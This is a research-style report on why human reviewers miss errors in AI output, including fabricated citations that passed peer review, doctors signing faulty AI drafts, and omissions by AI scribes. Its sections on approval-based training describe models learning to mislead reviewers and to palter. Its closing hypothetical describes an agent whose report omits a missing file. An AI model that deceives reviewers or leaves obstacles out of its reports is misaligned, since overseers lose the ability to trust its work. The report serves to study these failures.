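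Poor quality here included inconsistent or wrong answers, not only bad writing. But people can describe only the errors they noticed. Suppose that half of a model's false answers look poor and half look good, and that a user notices 80% of those that look poor and 5% of those that look good. Of the errors the user notices, 94% look poor, although the user misses more than half of all the errors. The user would then learn from experience to look for signs of poor quality, which well-written errors lack.

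Noticing errors did not make everyone more cautious either. About half of the users (49%) said that hallucinations had not changed their trust in language models, while 31% reported a large loss of trust. Some of that 31% first learned about hallucinations from an example in the survey.

### Detail and confidence

AI answers often give precise numbers, extra facts and references in a confident tone. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied these features in an experiment with 304 people. Before and after reading an AI answer, participants used a slider to rate how likely they thought a factual claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion. Less detailed answers had one source, one key fact and at most one statistic, while detailed answers had at least two of each. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral, or assertive ("Undoubtedly").

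| AI answer | Average shift toward the AI's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 |
| Neutral | 15.6 |
| Assertive | 13.2 |

Detailed answers also moved people further toward the AI's position than answers with little detail did, and more than doubled the odds that a participant would switch sides. Wu and colleagues report an average shift of 11.6 points for both levels of detail, but this must be a mistake, because their statistical model shows a clear difference between the two. If 11.6 is the figure for answers with little detail, the averages in the table imply about 14.7 for detailed ones.

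The neutral tone was the most persuasive, and models also use it by default. Wu and colleagues noticed that the model they used rarely hedged unless told to. They suggest that sounding overconfident makes an answer less persuasive. Assertive answers still shifted people's opinions more than hedged ones did, but were no more likely to make people switch sides.

These results measure persuasion, which is not always harmful. In the factual task the AI was always right, so participants who moved toward its answer became more accurate, and the share who took the correct side rose from 63% to 80%. The experiment therefore cannot show how much more likely people are to accept a wrong answer when it is detailed. It also cannot separate the effects of numbers, facts and sources, because all three increased together, and the detailed answers were presumably longer as well. Wu and colleagues cite an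 experiment by Danry and colleagues that comes closer to testing wrong answers, in which misleading AI explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones.

People with firm opinions changed their views less. Expert reviewers may therefore be harder to sway, though firm opinions can be wrong. Wu and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and colleagues in which users were more likely to verify an answer that contained phrases such as "I'm not sure". Such hedging would help reviewers only if models hedged more when they were wrong.

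### Sources and pictures

References make text more believable even to readers who never open them. According to Ryser and colleagues, earlier experiments found that people trust AI answers more when they include references, even invented or irrelevant ones, and that this trust usually falls once people check the references.

Zhang and colleagues tested a stronger version of the same cue. They gave some summaries a panel that showed how many claims had been verified, such as five out of five, and named the sources. Participants gave true summaries an average rating of 8.08 with a panel showing that every claim had been verified, compared with 5.78 without a panel. They gave false summaries an average of 3.93 with a panel showing that no claims had been verified, compared with 6.28 without one. Participants paid attention to the panel, although the summaries in each condition again covered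 different topics.

But the researchers had set every score by hand to be correct. When they tested an automatic version on 200 AI answers, the amount of supporting evidence it found separated true answers from false ones no better than chance. Many web pages can support a common misconception. No participant saw a false summary with a full score, so the experiment does not show how many people such a panel would mislead.

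Pictures can also make claims more believable without supporting them. In 2012, Newman and colleagues showed people the names of little-known celebrities and asked some whether each celebrity was alive and others whether each was dead. Both groups were more likely to say yes when the name appeared with a photograph of the celebrity at work. These were quick judgements about unfamiliar names, so the study is only weak evidence about how people review illustrated AI reports.

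Reviewers may rely more on these cues as their work gets harder. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed but wrong answers. The researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, so density may not be the only cause.

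### Training models on human approval

Models may also learn to produce the features that reviewers trust. Developers train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, describe in three steps. First, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Then a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model gives each answer a score r, so that

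P(people prefer A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If people choose the more confident of two equally accurate answers 73% of the time, the reward model will learn to score the more confident answer one point higher. The chatbot can then gain that point by sounding confident, whether or not it is right.

Training of this kind can make errors harder to catch even if it makes them rarer. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, and the people comparing answers recognise 60 of them as wrong. Training penalises those errors and reduces them to 10, but leaves the 40 that people accepted. The model now gives 50 wrong answers, and people with the same abilities would miss 40 of them, which raises the share missed from 40% to 80%.

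People comparing two answers tend to prefer the longer one. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 24 people reading pairs of answers from a collection of conversations that developers use for training. The answers marked as preferred in the collection were much longer than the rejected ones. The difference was 3.37 standard deviations when averaged over about 30 pairs per reader, but would be roughly 0.6 for a single pair. Readers also spent slightly less time per word on the preferred answers, which fits the idea that people favour text that is easy to process. But a longer answer may be more complete, and a clearer one may be better, so these results do not show that people chose answers for their appearance rather than their quality.

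The best-known direct test is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues. They trained models on human approval and asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. After the training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long passages and by 18 points for programming problems. The training did not make the models better at the tasks. The effect would probably be smaller for reviewers without a time limit.

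Developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, so an answer that only looks right gets no reward. Most of what reviewers read, such as a summary of a clinic's annual report, has no such automatic check.

A later analysis by Liang and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that approval-based training also made models more indifferent to the truth and more prone to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. As with omissions, reviewers would not find the problem by looking up each sentence of such an answer.

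## Fabricated references that passed expert review

References are a good test of human review because anyone with a bibliographic database can check whether a cited article exists. Most false references look like real ones, so reviewers can detect them only by checking a source. A few are plainly wrong even without looking them up, and these are some of the best evidence about what reviewers do.

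### One hundred false references at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious conferences in AI research, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submitted papers in 2025, after three to five researchers had reviewed each one. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, then scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers for references that did not seem to exist, and its staff checked the ones the software flagged. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 false references in 53 papers, about one paper in 90, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. The Decoder reports in *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* that GPTZero was also using the analysis to promote a new product for checking references. This calls for some caution, but GPTZero published every false reference with a comment on what was wrong, so anyone can check the list.

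Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by the main thing wrong with each.

| Type | References | Example | Why a reader might accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented | 66 | A paper on an "event spatio-temporal transformer" at a real 2023 conference | The title uses the right vocabulary |
| Partial corruption | 27 | Nine researchers who did publish together in 2020, with the wrong title, volume and pages | The names are familiar |
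| Identifier of another paper | 4 | A paper on "few-shot learning" with a link that opens a different paper | The link works |
| Unfilled placeholder | 2 | A driving benchmark by "Firstname Lastname and Others" | No obvious reason |
| Merely plausible title | 1 | A 2023 article by "Nanda, N.", apparently a researcher who wrote similar ones that year | The author and subject fit |

Ansari suggests that a hurried reviewer asks whether the title suits the field, whether the link works and whether the names are familiar. Most of the false references would pass at least one of these checks. One credits Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba with a paper on predicting which adverts people click. The title comes from one real paper, and the authors, year and conference come from another. Kingma and Ba are famous in the field for a method of training neural networks, so many NeurIPS reviewers could have recognised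 the mistake from memory. As in the Moses illusion, each part of the reference suits the context, but the parts don't belong together.

### How far to trust the categories

Ansari coded all of the references alone, so nobody knows whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. Some of the boundaries between categories are unclear. Four references have another paper's identifier as their main fault, but Ansari recorded the same fault as a secondary feature of 29 more. Together, these make up a third of the references, and they would all pass a check that the link works.

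Ansari reports that all 100 references combined more than one kind of deception, but this follows from the method, because Ansari gave every reference both a main category and a secondary one. Ansari also rates how hard each type is to detect, from trivial for placeholders to very hard for misdirected links, but did not test any readers. Wholly invented references make up two thirds of the list, though Ansari labels the example of one "easy" to detect. If difficulty determined which references got past reviewers, that share would be surprising unless the models had produced far more of this type to begin with.

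The mix was also different in computing education research. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) searched that field's papers for false references, and a second person checked the ones they could not find. They confirmed 30 in 14 papers. Thirteen were wholly invented, and 17 combined a real title with false details, always including at least one invented or misattributed author. One of the 17 had the correct title, conference and identifier but credited the paper to three prominent scholars who had not written it. The search method may partly explain the higher share of partly false references, since about half of the candidates were real titles whose listed authors did not match.

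Like any list of missed errors, neither set can show which types reviewers miss most often.

### Were reviewers deceived, or did they not check?

Ansari gives two explanations for the failure of review. One is that the references were convincing enough to deceive reviewers. The other is that reviewers at leading conferences do not normally check references. If the reviewers did not check, it made no difference how convincing a reference was, and the cues in the table explain very little of the failure.

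At least seven of the references on GPTZero's list contain obvious errors, which suggests that nobody checked them. Two are by "Firstname Lastname", two are by John Doe and Jane Smith or John Smith and Jane Doe, and three have identifiers that end in "XXXX" instead of digits. These seven appeared in four papers, each with at least three reviewers.

One of the four papers contained 13 false references. If it cited 60 works, a reviewer who looked up three at random would have a 53% chance of picking at least one false reference. If three reviewers each did this, the chance that at least one of them would pick a false reference would be 89%. Probably none of the reviewers made even a small spot check.

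In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 94 researchers, 30 of whom answered questions about their work as reviewers. Seven of the 30 said they check the reference section carefully, 18 said they skim it and 5 said they do not check it. Only two said they frequently click a link to confirm that a cited paper exists. When asked what they look for, 28 chose missing related work and 10 chose whether the papers exist. Twenty-four had never suspected a submission of containing a false reference. The sample is small, and reviewers may check less than they report because people tend to overstate their diligence.

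Reviewers also passed untraceable references before chatbots could write convincing ones. Xu and colleagues searched 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security for references that were untraceable or had a seriously wrong title. Between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers contained at least one in each year from 2020 to 2024, and the share rose to 1.61% in 2025. A 2022 security paper cites a conference paper called "Heimdallr" without naming any authors, and the researchers searched that conference's entire proceedings and did not find it. Some untraceable references may be to internal reports, but reviewers who routinely looked up references would have questioned those too.

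The survey casts doubt on one version of this explanation, that no reviewer even glanced at the reference lists. If the 30 reviewers surveyed are typical, the chance that all three reviewers of a paper ignore its references is (5/30)³, or about 0.5%. So either people exaggerated in the survey, or someone probably skimmed past "Firstname Lastname" without noticing it. A reviewer who skims for missing work is looking for particular papers, much as the radiologists in the gorilla experiment were looking for nodules. The reviewer could look straight at a placeholder and not consider whether the paper exists.

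Some reviewers may also have noticed a false reference and said little. NeurIPS treats false references as grounds for rejecting a paper, according to Shmatko and colleagues. But 61 of the 94 people in the survey said they would mention a single incorrect reference, such as one with the wrong year, among their minor comments, which authors could easily overlook. This is a less likely explanation for the paper with 13 false references, because 56 of the 94 said they would immediately reject a paper with more than five incorrect or fake references, and the other 38 said they would ask for an explanation.

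### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

The explanations make different predictions about which false references survive. Let p be the chance that a reviewer checks a given reference, h the chance that the check exposes a false reference of that type, and n the number of reviewers. If the reviewers work independently, the share of false references that survive is

(1 − ph)ⁿ

The table gives invented examples with four reviewers.

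| How often reviewers check | Obvious fakes that survive (h = 1) | Convincing fakes that survive (h = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely (p = 0.02) | 92% | 98% |
| Often (p = 0.5) | 6% | 52% |

If reviewers rarely check references, nearly all the fake ones should survive review, both obvious and convincing. If reviewers check often but convincing fakes deceive them, most of the obvious fakes should disappear while many convincing ones remain. A researcher could test this by counting the fakes of each type in the submitted and final versions of the same papers. GPTZero found more than 50 fake references in papers still under review for another conference, ICLR 2026, so collecting submitted versions is feasible.

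NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, so a researcher could also check whether any reviewer of the 53 papers questioned a reference. An experiment would give clearer evidence. Researchers could plant false references of each type in manuscripts, ask half of the reviewers to look up ten references, and record which links each reviewer opened. A reviewer who opened a link to the wrong paper and still accepted the reference would clearly have been deceived.

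Conferences could teach reviewers to compare each reference's title, authors and identifier. This would help if reviewers already check references but the fakes deceive them, and would do little if they see checking as someone else's job, as most researchers seem to. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 86 of 94 people said authors are primarily responsible for verifying references, and only three named reviewers.

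On present evidence, most of the fabricated references at NeurIPS passed review because reviewers did not check them. Deception may matter more earlier, when an author decides whether to keep a reference that a model suggested.

### Counting false references in 111 million

Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 suspicious references by hand. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead estimated the total number of false references without deciding which ones were false. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three hold preprints, which are papers posted before a journal has reviewed them: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles.

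The researchers' software searched two large databases for each reference's title and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and corrected titles the software had misread, which left 1.54% without a match. The researchers looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar and counted a reference as unmatched only if that search failed too.

An unmatched reference is not necessarily false. It may be to an obscure book, or contain a garbled title. But the share of unmatched references was fairly steady until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier share as the ordinary error rate and attribute the excess to language models:

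false references ≈ (unmatched share now − unmatched share before ChatGPT) × number of references

Suppose a collection gains a million references a year, and the unmatched share rises from 0.5% to 0.9%. The method would attribute 4,000 of the 9,000 unmatched references to language models, but it couldn't identify which 4,000.

By August 2025, an estimated 0.21% of references on bioRxiv were false, compared with 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 false references for the whole of 2025, but they had data only to August and assumed that the trend would continue. The annual figure is also less precise than it looks, because almost two thirds of the estimated total for August comes from PubMed Central, where they examined one recent paper in ten.

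The estimate would be too high if researchers had begun to cite more genuine works that the databases don't cover. But on arXiv the rate was higher in subfields where the writing showed more signs of AI use, which supports the link to language models. The estimate is more likely to be too low, because the method checks only titles. It would miss all 17 partial corruptions that Denny and colleagues found, which had real titles.

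Zhao and colleagues also found that when names in the false references matched real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications than the researchers named in comparable genuine references. This fits Ansari's suggestion that familiar names make false references look credible, although it doesn't show that the names influenced any reviewer.

### How many survive moderation and journal review

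The audit also covers arXiv, where moderators screen manuscripts before posting them. The share of false references in rejected manuscripts reached 2.2% by August 2025, about 4.5 times the share in accepted ones. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of false references passed moderation. Auditing reference lists is not part of the moderators' job, so this figure does not show how often people miss false references when they are looking for them. Moderators also did not necessarily notice the false references that were stopped, because they may have rejected those manuscripts for other faults.

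Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, and found that 85.3% of the false references remained. If each paper had three reviewers and they were responsible for every removal, each reviewer had about a 5% chance of removing a given false reference (1 − 0.853^(1/3)). The true chance is probably lower, because authors also cut and replace references when they revise a paper, and copy editors query incomplete ones. Telling whether anyone removed the references because they were false would require knowing how many genuine references also disappear between preprint and publication.

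The figure is still the closest available to a miss rate for expert review, and it fits the explanation that reviewers rarely check references. It does not prove that explanation, because Zhao and colleagues did not separate obvious fakes from convincing ones. The sample also excludes preprints that journals rejected, so it can't show whether reviewers rejected some papers because of their references.

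A journal's prestige offers limited protection against false references. Journals in the top tenth by scientific impact had markedly fewer of them, and those in the bottom tenth had more. In the middle range, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

### The rise at language research conferences

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) counted papers with false references at three leading language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Their software compared references in 17,842 papers with several databases and flagged 2,950 papers for checking by hand. They confirmed false references in 295 of these. The other 90% were false alarms, many caused by software misreading the reference list.

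| Year | Papers | Papers with a false reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7,236 | 20 | 0.28% |
| 2025 | 10,606 | 275 | 2.59% |

EMNLP, the last of the three conferences in 2025, published 154 of the 275 papers. These were 3.7% of all the papers it published. Sakai and colleagues stopped checking a paper once they found one false reference, so they counted papers rather than references. They also searched mainly for references to these conferences and to arXiv, so the count is a minimum.

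False references are usually scattered among genuine ones. In about two thirds of the 295 papers, the software flagged only one or two references. The median paper cites 39 works, so if one is false, a reviewer who looks up five at random has about a 13% chance of picking it. Spot checks work well on a paper with many false references, such as the one with 13, but most affected papers have far fewer.

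Sakai and colleagues found some sign that review filters out affected papers. In the review round linked to ACL 2025, the software flagged 30.3% of the submissions that authors had made public, compared with 17.7% of the papers that the conference published. For EMNLP 2025, the figures were 24.3% and 18.8%. But most flags are false alarms, only about one submission in six was public, and reviewers may have rejected careless papers for other reasons.

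Even a reviewer who looks up a reference can accept a false one. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for an ACL 2024 paper that does not exist, apparently created because other papers cite it. Zhao and colleagues report that such entries have become much more common since 2024. They counted a title as valid if several papers cited it consistently, so their estimate would leave out false references that spread this way. Searching for the title is a reasonable check, but trying to open the paper itself would prevent this mistake.

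### A consultancy's report on AI

Similar references appear outside academic research. In October 2025 the consultancy KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that five of the report's 45 references accurately identified a real source, 28 gave a real source the wrong title or other false details, and 12 were too vague to trace. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, the Financial Times verified errors that GPTZero had found, and UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed the report's claims about them. KPMG withdrew the report, as Tech Edition's *KPMG withdraws AI report after investigation uncovers widespread inaccuracies* describes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed how much KPMG used AI to write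 the report.

Partial corruption was far more common here than at NeurIPS, although GPTZero defined the categories differently and KPMG's short references gave it less to check. GPTZero also judged that around half of the claims with references were false or misattributed. One claim about a Japanese railway's AI agents cited a 2019 press release, published years before companies could buy such systems. The date was in the reference, so an informed reader could have questioned the claim without opening the source. Readers could catch the error in another claim, about the telecoms company KPN, only by reading the source, because the article exists but the "agents" in it are people.

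## Wrong and missing facts in drafts that professionals sign

Most researchers seem to think that authors, not reviewers, should check a paper's references. A doctor who sends a patient an AI-drafted reply can't leave the checking to someone else, because the reply goes out under the doctor's name. More than 100 health systems use language models to draft such replies, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

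### Twenty physicians and four faulty replies

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of how well doctors check these drafts. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics took part in a simulation in which they received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit each draft before sending it. Four of the drafts contained planted errors.

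| Error in the draft | Kind | What a physician needed to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt name of a medicine | Inaccuracy | Familiarity with the medicine |
| Outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination | Inaccuracy | Knowledge of the current advice |
| Urgent signs of a possible blood clot ignored | Omission | The patient's message and medical knowledge |
| Signs of diabetic ketoacidosis in a child ignored | Omission | The patient's message and medical knowledge |

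Diabetic ketoacidosis is a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The draft gave general advice about stomach viruses instead, so it also contained a wrong explanation that a physician could have objected to.

The medical reference service epocrates reports that, for each error, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to make an adequate correction. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis, and only one physician corrected all four drafts.

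Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 left each error in, so at least four must have edited the draft but either missed the error or let it stand. A clinic that treated any edit as proof of review would have counted those replies as checked.

Reviewers at NeurIPS would have had to search a database to catch the false references, but the physicians didn't need to look anything up to catch these errors. The signs of a blood clot and of ketoacidosis were in the patient's message, which the physician had to read anyway, and the misspelling was visible on the page. Some physicians may have seen the misspelling and assumed that the patient would understand, so we can't count all of those misses as failures to notice it.

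In a survey afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use and 90% said they trusted them. Biro and colleagues suggest several reasons for the misses, including overwork, overreliance on automation, and a loss of vigilance because most of the drafts were sound. The study can't show which of these mattered, since all the physicians did the same task under the same conditions.

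The sample is also too small to give precise rates. If five of 20 physicians catch an error, the true rate could be from about 11% to 47%. If seven catch it, the rate could be from about 18% to 57%. The study could therefore miss a large difference in how hard two kinds of error are to catch, especially as it included only two errors of each kind.

The study also didn't include physicians who answered the same messages without a draft. If half of them had also mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug, the draft would have raised the share who missed it from 50% to 75%, and the other misses would be ordinary errors of diagnosis. The study had no drafts written by people either, so it can't show whether physicians check a colleague's work more carefully than an AI's.

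The simulation may overstate how often doctors send AI drafts to real patients without editing them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the AI drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before sending. But some physicians edited a faulty draft without correcting the error, so an edited draft can still be wrong.

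### Why a missing fact is hard to notice

An omission, unlike a wrong dose, isn't on the page for a reader to see, and the text around it still reads normally. The models of visual search described earlier explain how people fail to select or recognise a target, but with an omission there is no target to select.

People also have trouble noticing what is missing from simple shapes. They quickly find one circle with a line through it among plain circles, and adding more plain circles hardly slows them down. When they have to find the one plain circle among circles with lines, each added circle makes the search longer. Psychologists call this a search asymmetry. In a related finding, the feature-positive effect, people and other animals learn more easily from the presence of a feature than from its absence. A doctor may soon learn that an unfamiliar drug name is a sign of a bad draft, but take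 much longer to learn the same about a missing line on allergies.

These experiments are only an analogy for reviewing a note. Someone looking for the plain circle knows which feature is missing and can see every place it might be, while a doctor reading a note has to rely on their own expectations of what it should contain. A doctor who expects every note to mention allergies may notice when one doesn't, which is the idea behind checklists for missing content. A missing fact specific to one visit, such as a patient's remark about recent weight loss, should be harder to notice from the note alone because the doctor has no routine reason to expect it.

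In *For the record*, a review of AI systems that write medical records, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) also suggest that omissions may be especially hard to spot because reviewers have to notice what is missing.

Language models have the same difficulty when they act as reviewers. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of medical notes that differed by a single error and had a model score each note against the transcript of the consultation. Across eight versions of the instructions, the model gave the faulty note the lower score in 79 to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63% when it was a missing fact. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%.

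Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary versions | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.13 |
| Listing and checking in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.24 |
| Listing and checking in one step | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.20 |

The last two methods have almost the same sensitivity, so the one-step version catches more omissions mainly because it flags problems more readily. Both still miss most omissions. But the list gives the model something definite to look for, so the improvement supports the idea that missing facts are hard to detect because there is nothing to examine.

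There is much less evidence that people find omissions harder to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as inaccuracies, and suggest that the difficulty may be specific to machines. Four drafts, one of which combined an omission with a wrong explanation, are weak evidence for that. They also cite a study in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, and another in which radiologists found an average of 61.8% of missing words that a reader could detect from the report itself. These studies used different tasks, so their rates can't be compared with the rates for inaccuracies elsewhere. The claim that people miss omissions more often is based mainly on reasoning from the experiments with shapes.

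### What AI scribes leave out

Omissions matter in medical notes even if people catch them as often as other errors, because they are so common. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the doctor to correct and sign. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven commercial scribes and compared the notes with the transcripts. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors. The rest were inaccuracies (8.3%), such as pain recorded in the wrong part of the body, and hallucinations (7.8%), such as a non-smoker recorded as a pipe smoker.

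Four doctors then rated how serious each error was. They judged only 5.3% of the omissions to be serious, compared with 18.8% of the hallucinations and 17.6% of the inaccuracies. Omissions still accounted for 60% of the serious errors because they were so common. A reviewer who looked only for invented or altered facts would have missed most of the serious errors.

These figures describe what the scribes left out. They don't measure how often doctors notice the omissions, but if doctors missed two thirds of each kind of error, about 84% of the errors in the signed notes would still be omissions.

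Doctors also find omissions to be the most common problem when they assess drafts of their own notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in which physicians rated 356 drafts, usually within hours of seeing the patient. They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real information that the AI scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. These figures cover only the errors that physicians noticed, so they exclude anything that the scribe left out and the physician had also forgotten.

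In the same trial, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. The physicians who rated drafts found no fault with 68% of them, so an unedited note may have needed no changes. The share of unedited notes is therefore a poor measure of how carefully people review.

Doctors leave things out of their own notes too. Fox and colleagues used language models to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two research collections with the transcripts, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. In the larger collection, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. O'Kane and colleagues cite a direct comparison in which AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information but more likely to add unnecessary or invented detail. A high count of omissions therefore does not prove that an AI scribe does worse than the doctor it replaces. But doctors choose what to leave out of notes they write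 themselves, and they may not realise what a scribe has left out of a draft they sign.

Human review can remove many transcription errors. O'Kane and colleagues report that it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That result may not apply to AI scribes, because a misheard word often makes a sentence look odd, while a scribe's omission leaves the text fluent.

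### How the review instruction changes the error count

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) found that omissions were not the most common error. The audit ran 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. A language model searched the notes for possible errors in twelve passes, devoting each of the first eleven to one kind. Two models then tried to refute each possible error that the first model had rated important enough, and a third settled their disagreements. Of 5,898 possible errors, 618 survived, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one of these.

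In one of the surviving errors, the note from a telephone consultation described an examination of a rash, although the clinician had said aloud that they could not examine the patient. Another note called a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug, when the patient's name was inaudible on the recording. A third note halved the dose of paracetamol that the clinician had specified.

Only 23.1% of the verified errors were omissions. Fox and colleagues attribute the low share partly to their strict standard. The reviewing models accepted 24.6% of the candidates from the search for fabrications but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. To reject a suspected fabrication, a reviewer has to find the statement in the transcript, but it can reject a suspected omission by arguing that the note did not need the fact. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the models rejected 10 because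 the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, even if a doctor would not have looked for it there.

The researchers measured the effect of the standard by changing only the instruction for 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 candidate errors. The strict instruction was to refute a candidate if there was any defensible way to do so. The lenient one was to keep any candidate that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

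| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates accepted as errors | Notes with at least one error | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both, with a third model settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

The same model reading the same notes accepted more than eight times as many candidate errors under the lenient instruction as under the strict one. It also kept every candidate it had accepted under the strict instruction. We would expect this pattern if the instruction changed the model's criterion but not its sensitivity. However, nobody knows which candidates are truly errors, so d′, the measure of sensitivity, can't be calculated.

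Any published error rate for AI notes therefore depends on the reviewers' standard as well as the quality of the notes. A vendor that reports errors in 28% of its notes may have a worse product than one that reports errors in 90%. Comparisons between products in a single study are unreliable for the same reason. The share of candidates accepted differed by a factor of 4.5 between the three scribes under the strict standard but by only 1.2 under the lenient one, and two of the scribes swapped ranks. Rates should be more stable for errors that reviewers can check with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cited article exists.

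The same problem affects miss rates, because the number of errors a reviewer missed depends on how many there were to find. In this sample, the strict panel found an average of 1.2 errors per note, and the lenient reviewer found 8.9. If a doctor corrected one error in each note, and both standards counted it as an error, the doctor's miss rate would be about 17% by the strict standard and 89% by the lenient one.

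The review standard does not fully explain why this audit found so few omissions. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors in other audits that Fox and colleagues cite, but at most 34% in this one under any of the four standards in the table. The other audits also used different scribes and consultations, and a person checking a transcript for missing facts may find more of them than a language model does.

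Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which candidates the panel had accepted. They upheld 32 of 33 accepted errors, but also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be errors. The strict count may therefore be too low, or people who are asked to confirm an error may tend to agree that it is one, since the clinicians rejected only one of the 46 items. Fox and colleagues, who build evaluation tools commercially, did not measure how many of the errors a doctor would catch before signing.

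### Obstacles missing from agents' reports

People who delegate work to AI agents can face a similar problem. An agent carries out a task over many steps, such as writing and testing a program, and then reports what it did. The report may omit an obstacle that blocked part of the work.

Suppose a treasurer asks an agent to add up a year's invoices from monthly files, but the March file is missing. The agent adds up the other eleven and reports the total. The arithmetic is correct and the report reads well, so the treasurer could check every figure in it without noticing that March is missing.

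The treasurer is probably in a worse position to notice an error than a doctor signing a note. The doctor took part in the consultation and may remember what the patient said, but the treasurer did not watch the agent work and would have to check the files or the agent's log.

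## Rare errors and AI advice: what makes reviewers slower to object

A treasurer whose agent has added up the invoices correctly ten times has good reason to expect the eleventh total to be correct, but such expectations make errors easier to overlook. People who seldom find what they are looking for become more likely to miss it when it is there, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers had no time limit. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, gives the lowest share of pictures with a tool as 2% instead of 1%, and adds that false alarms became less common as misses rose.

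Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's regular screening work over nine months. This raised the share of patients with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half of the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during regular screening, and at least one of them found each of the other eight, so all 15 were detectable.

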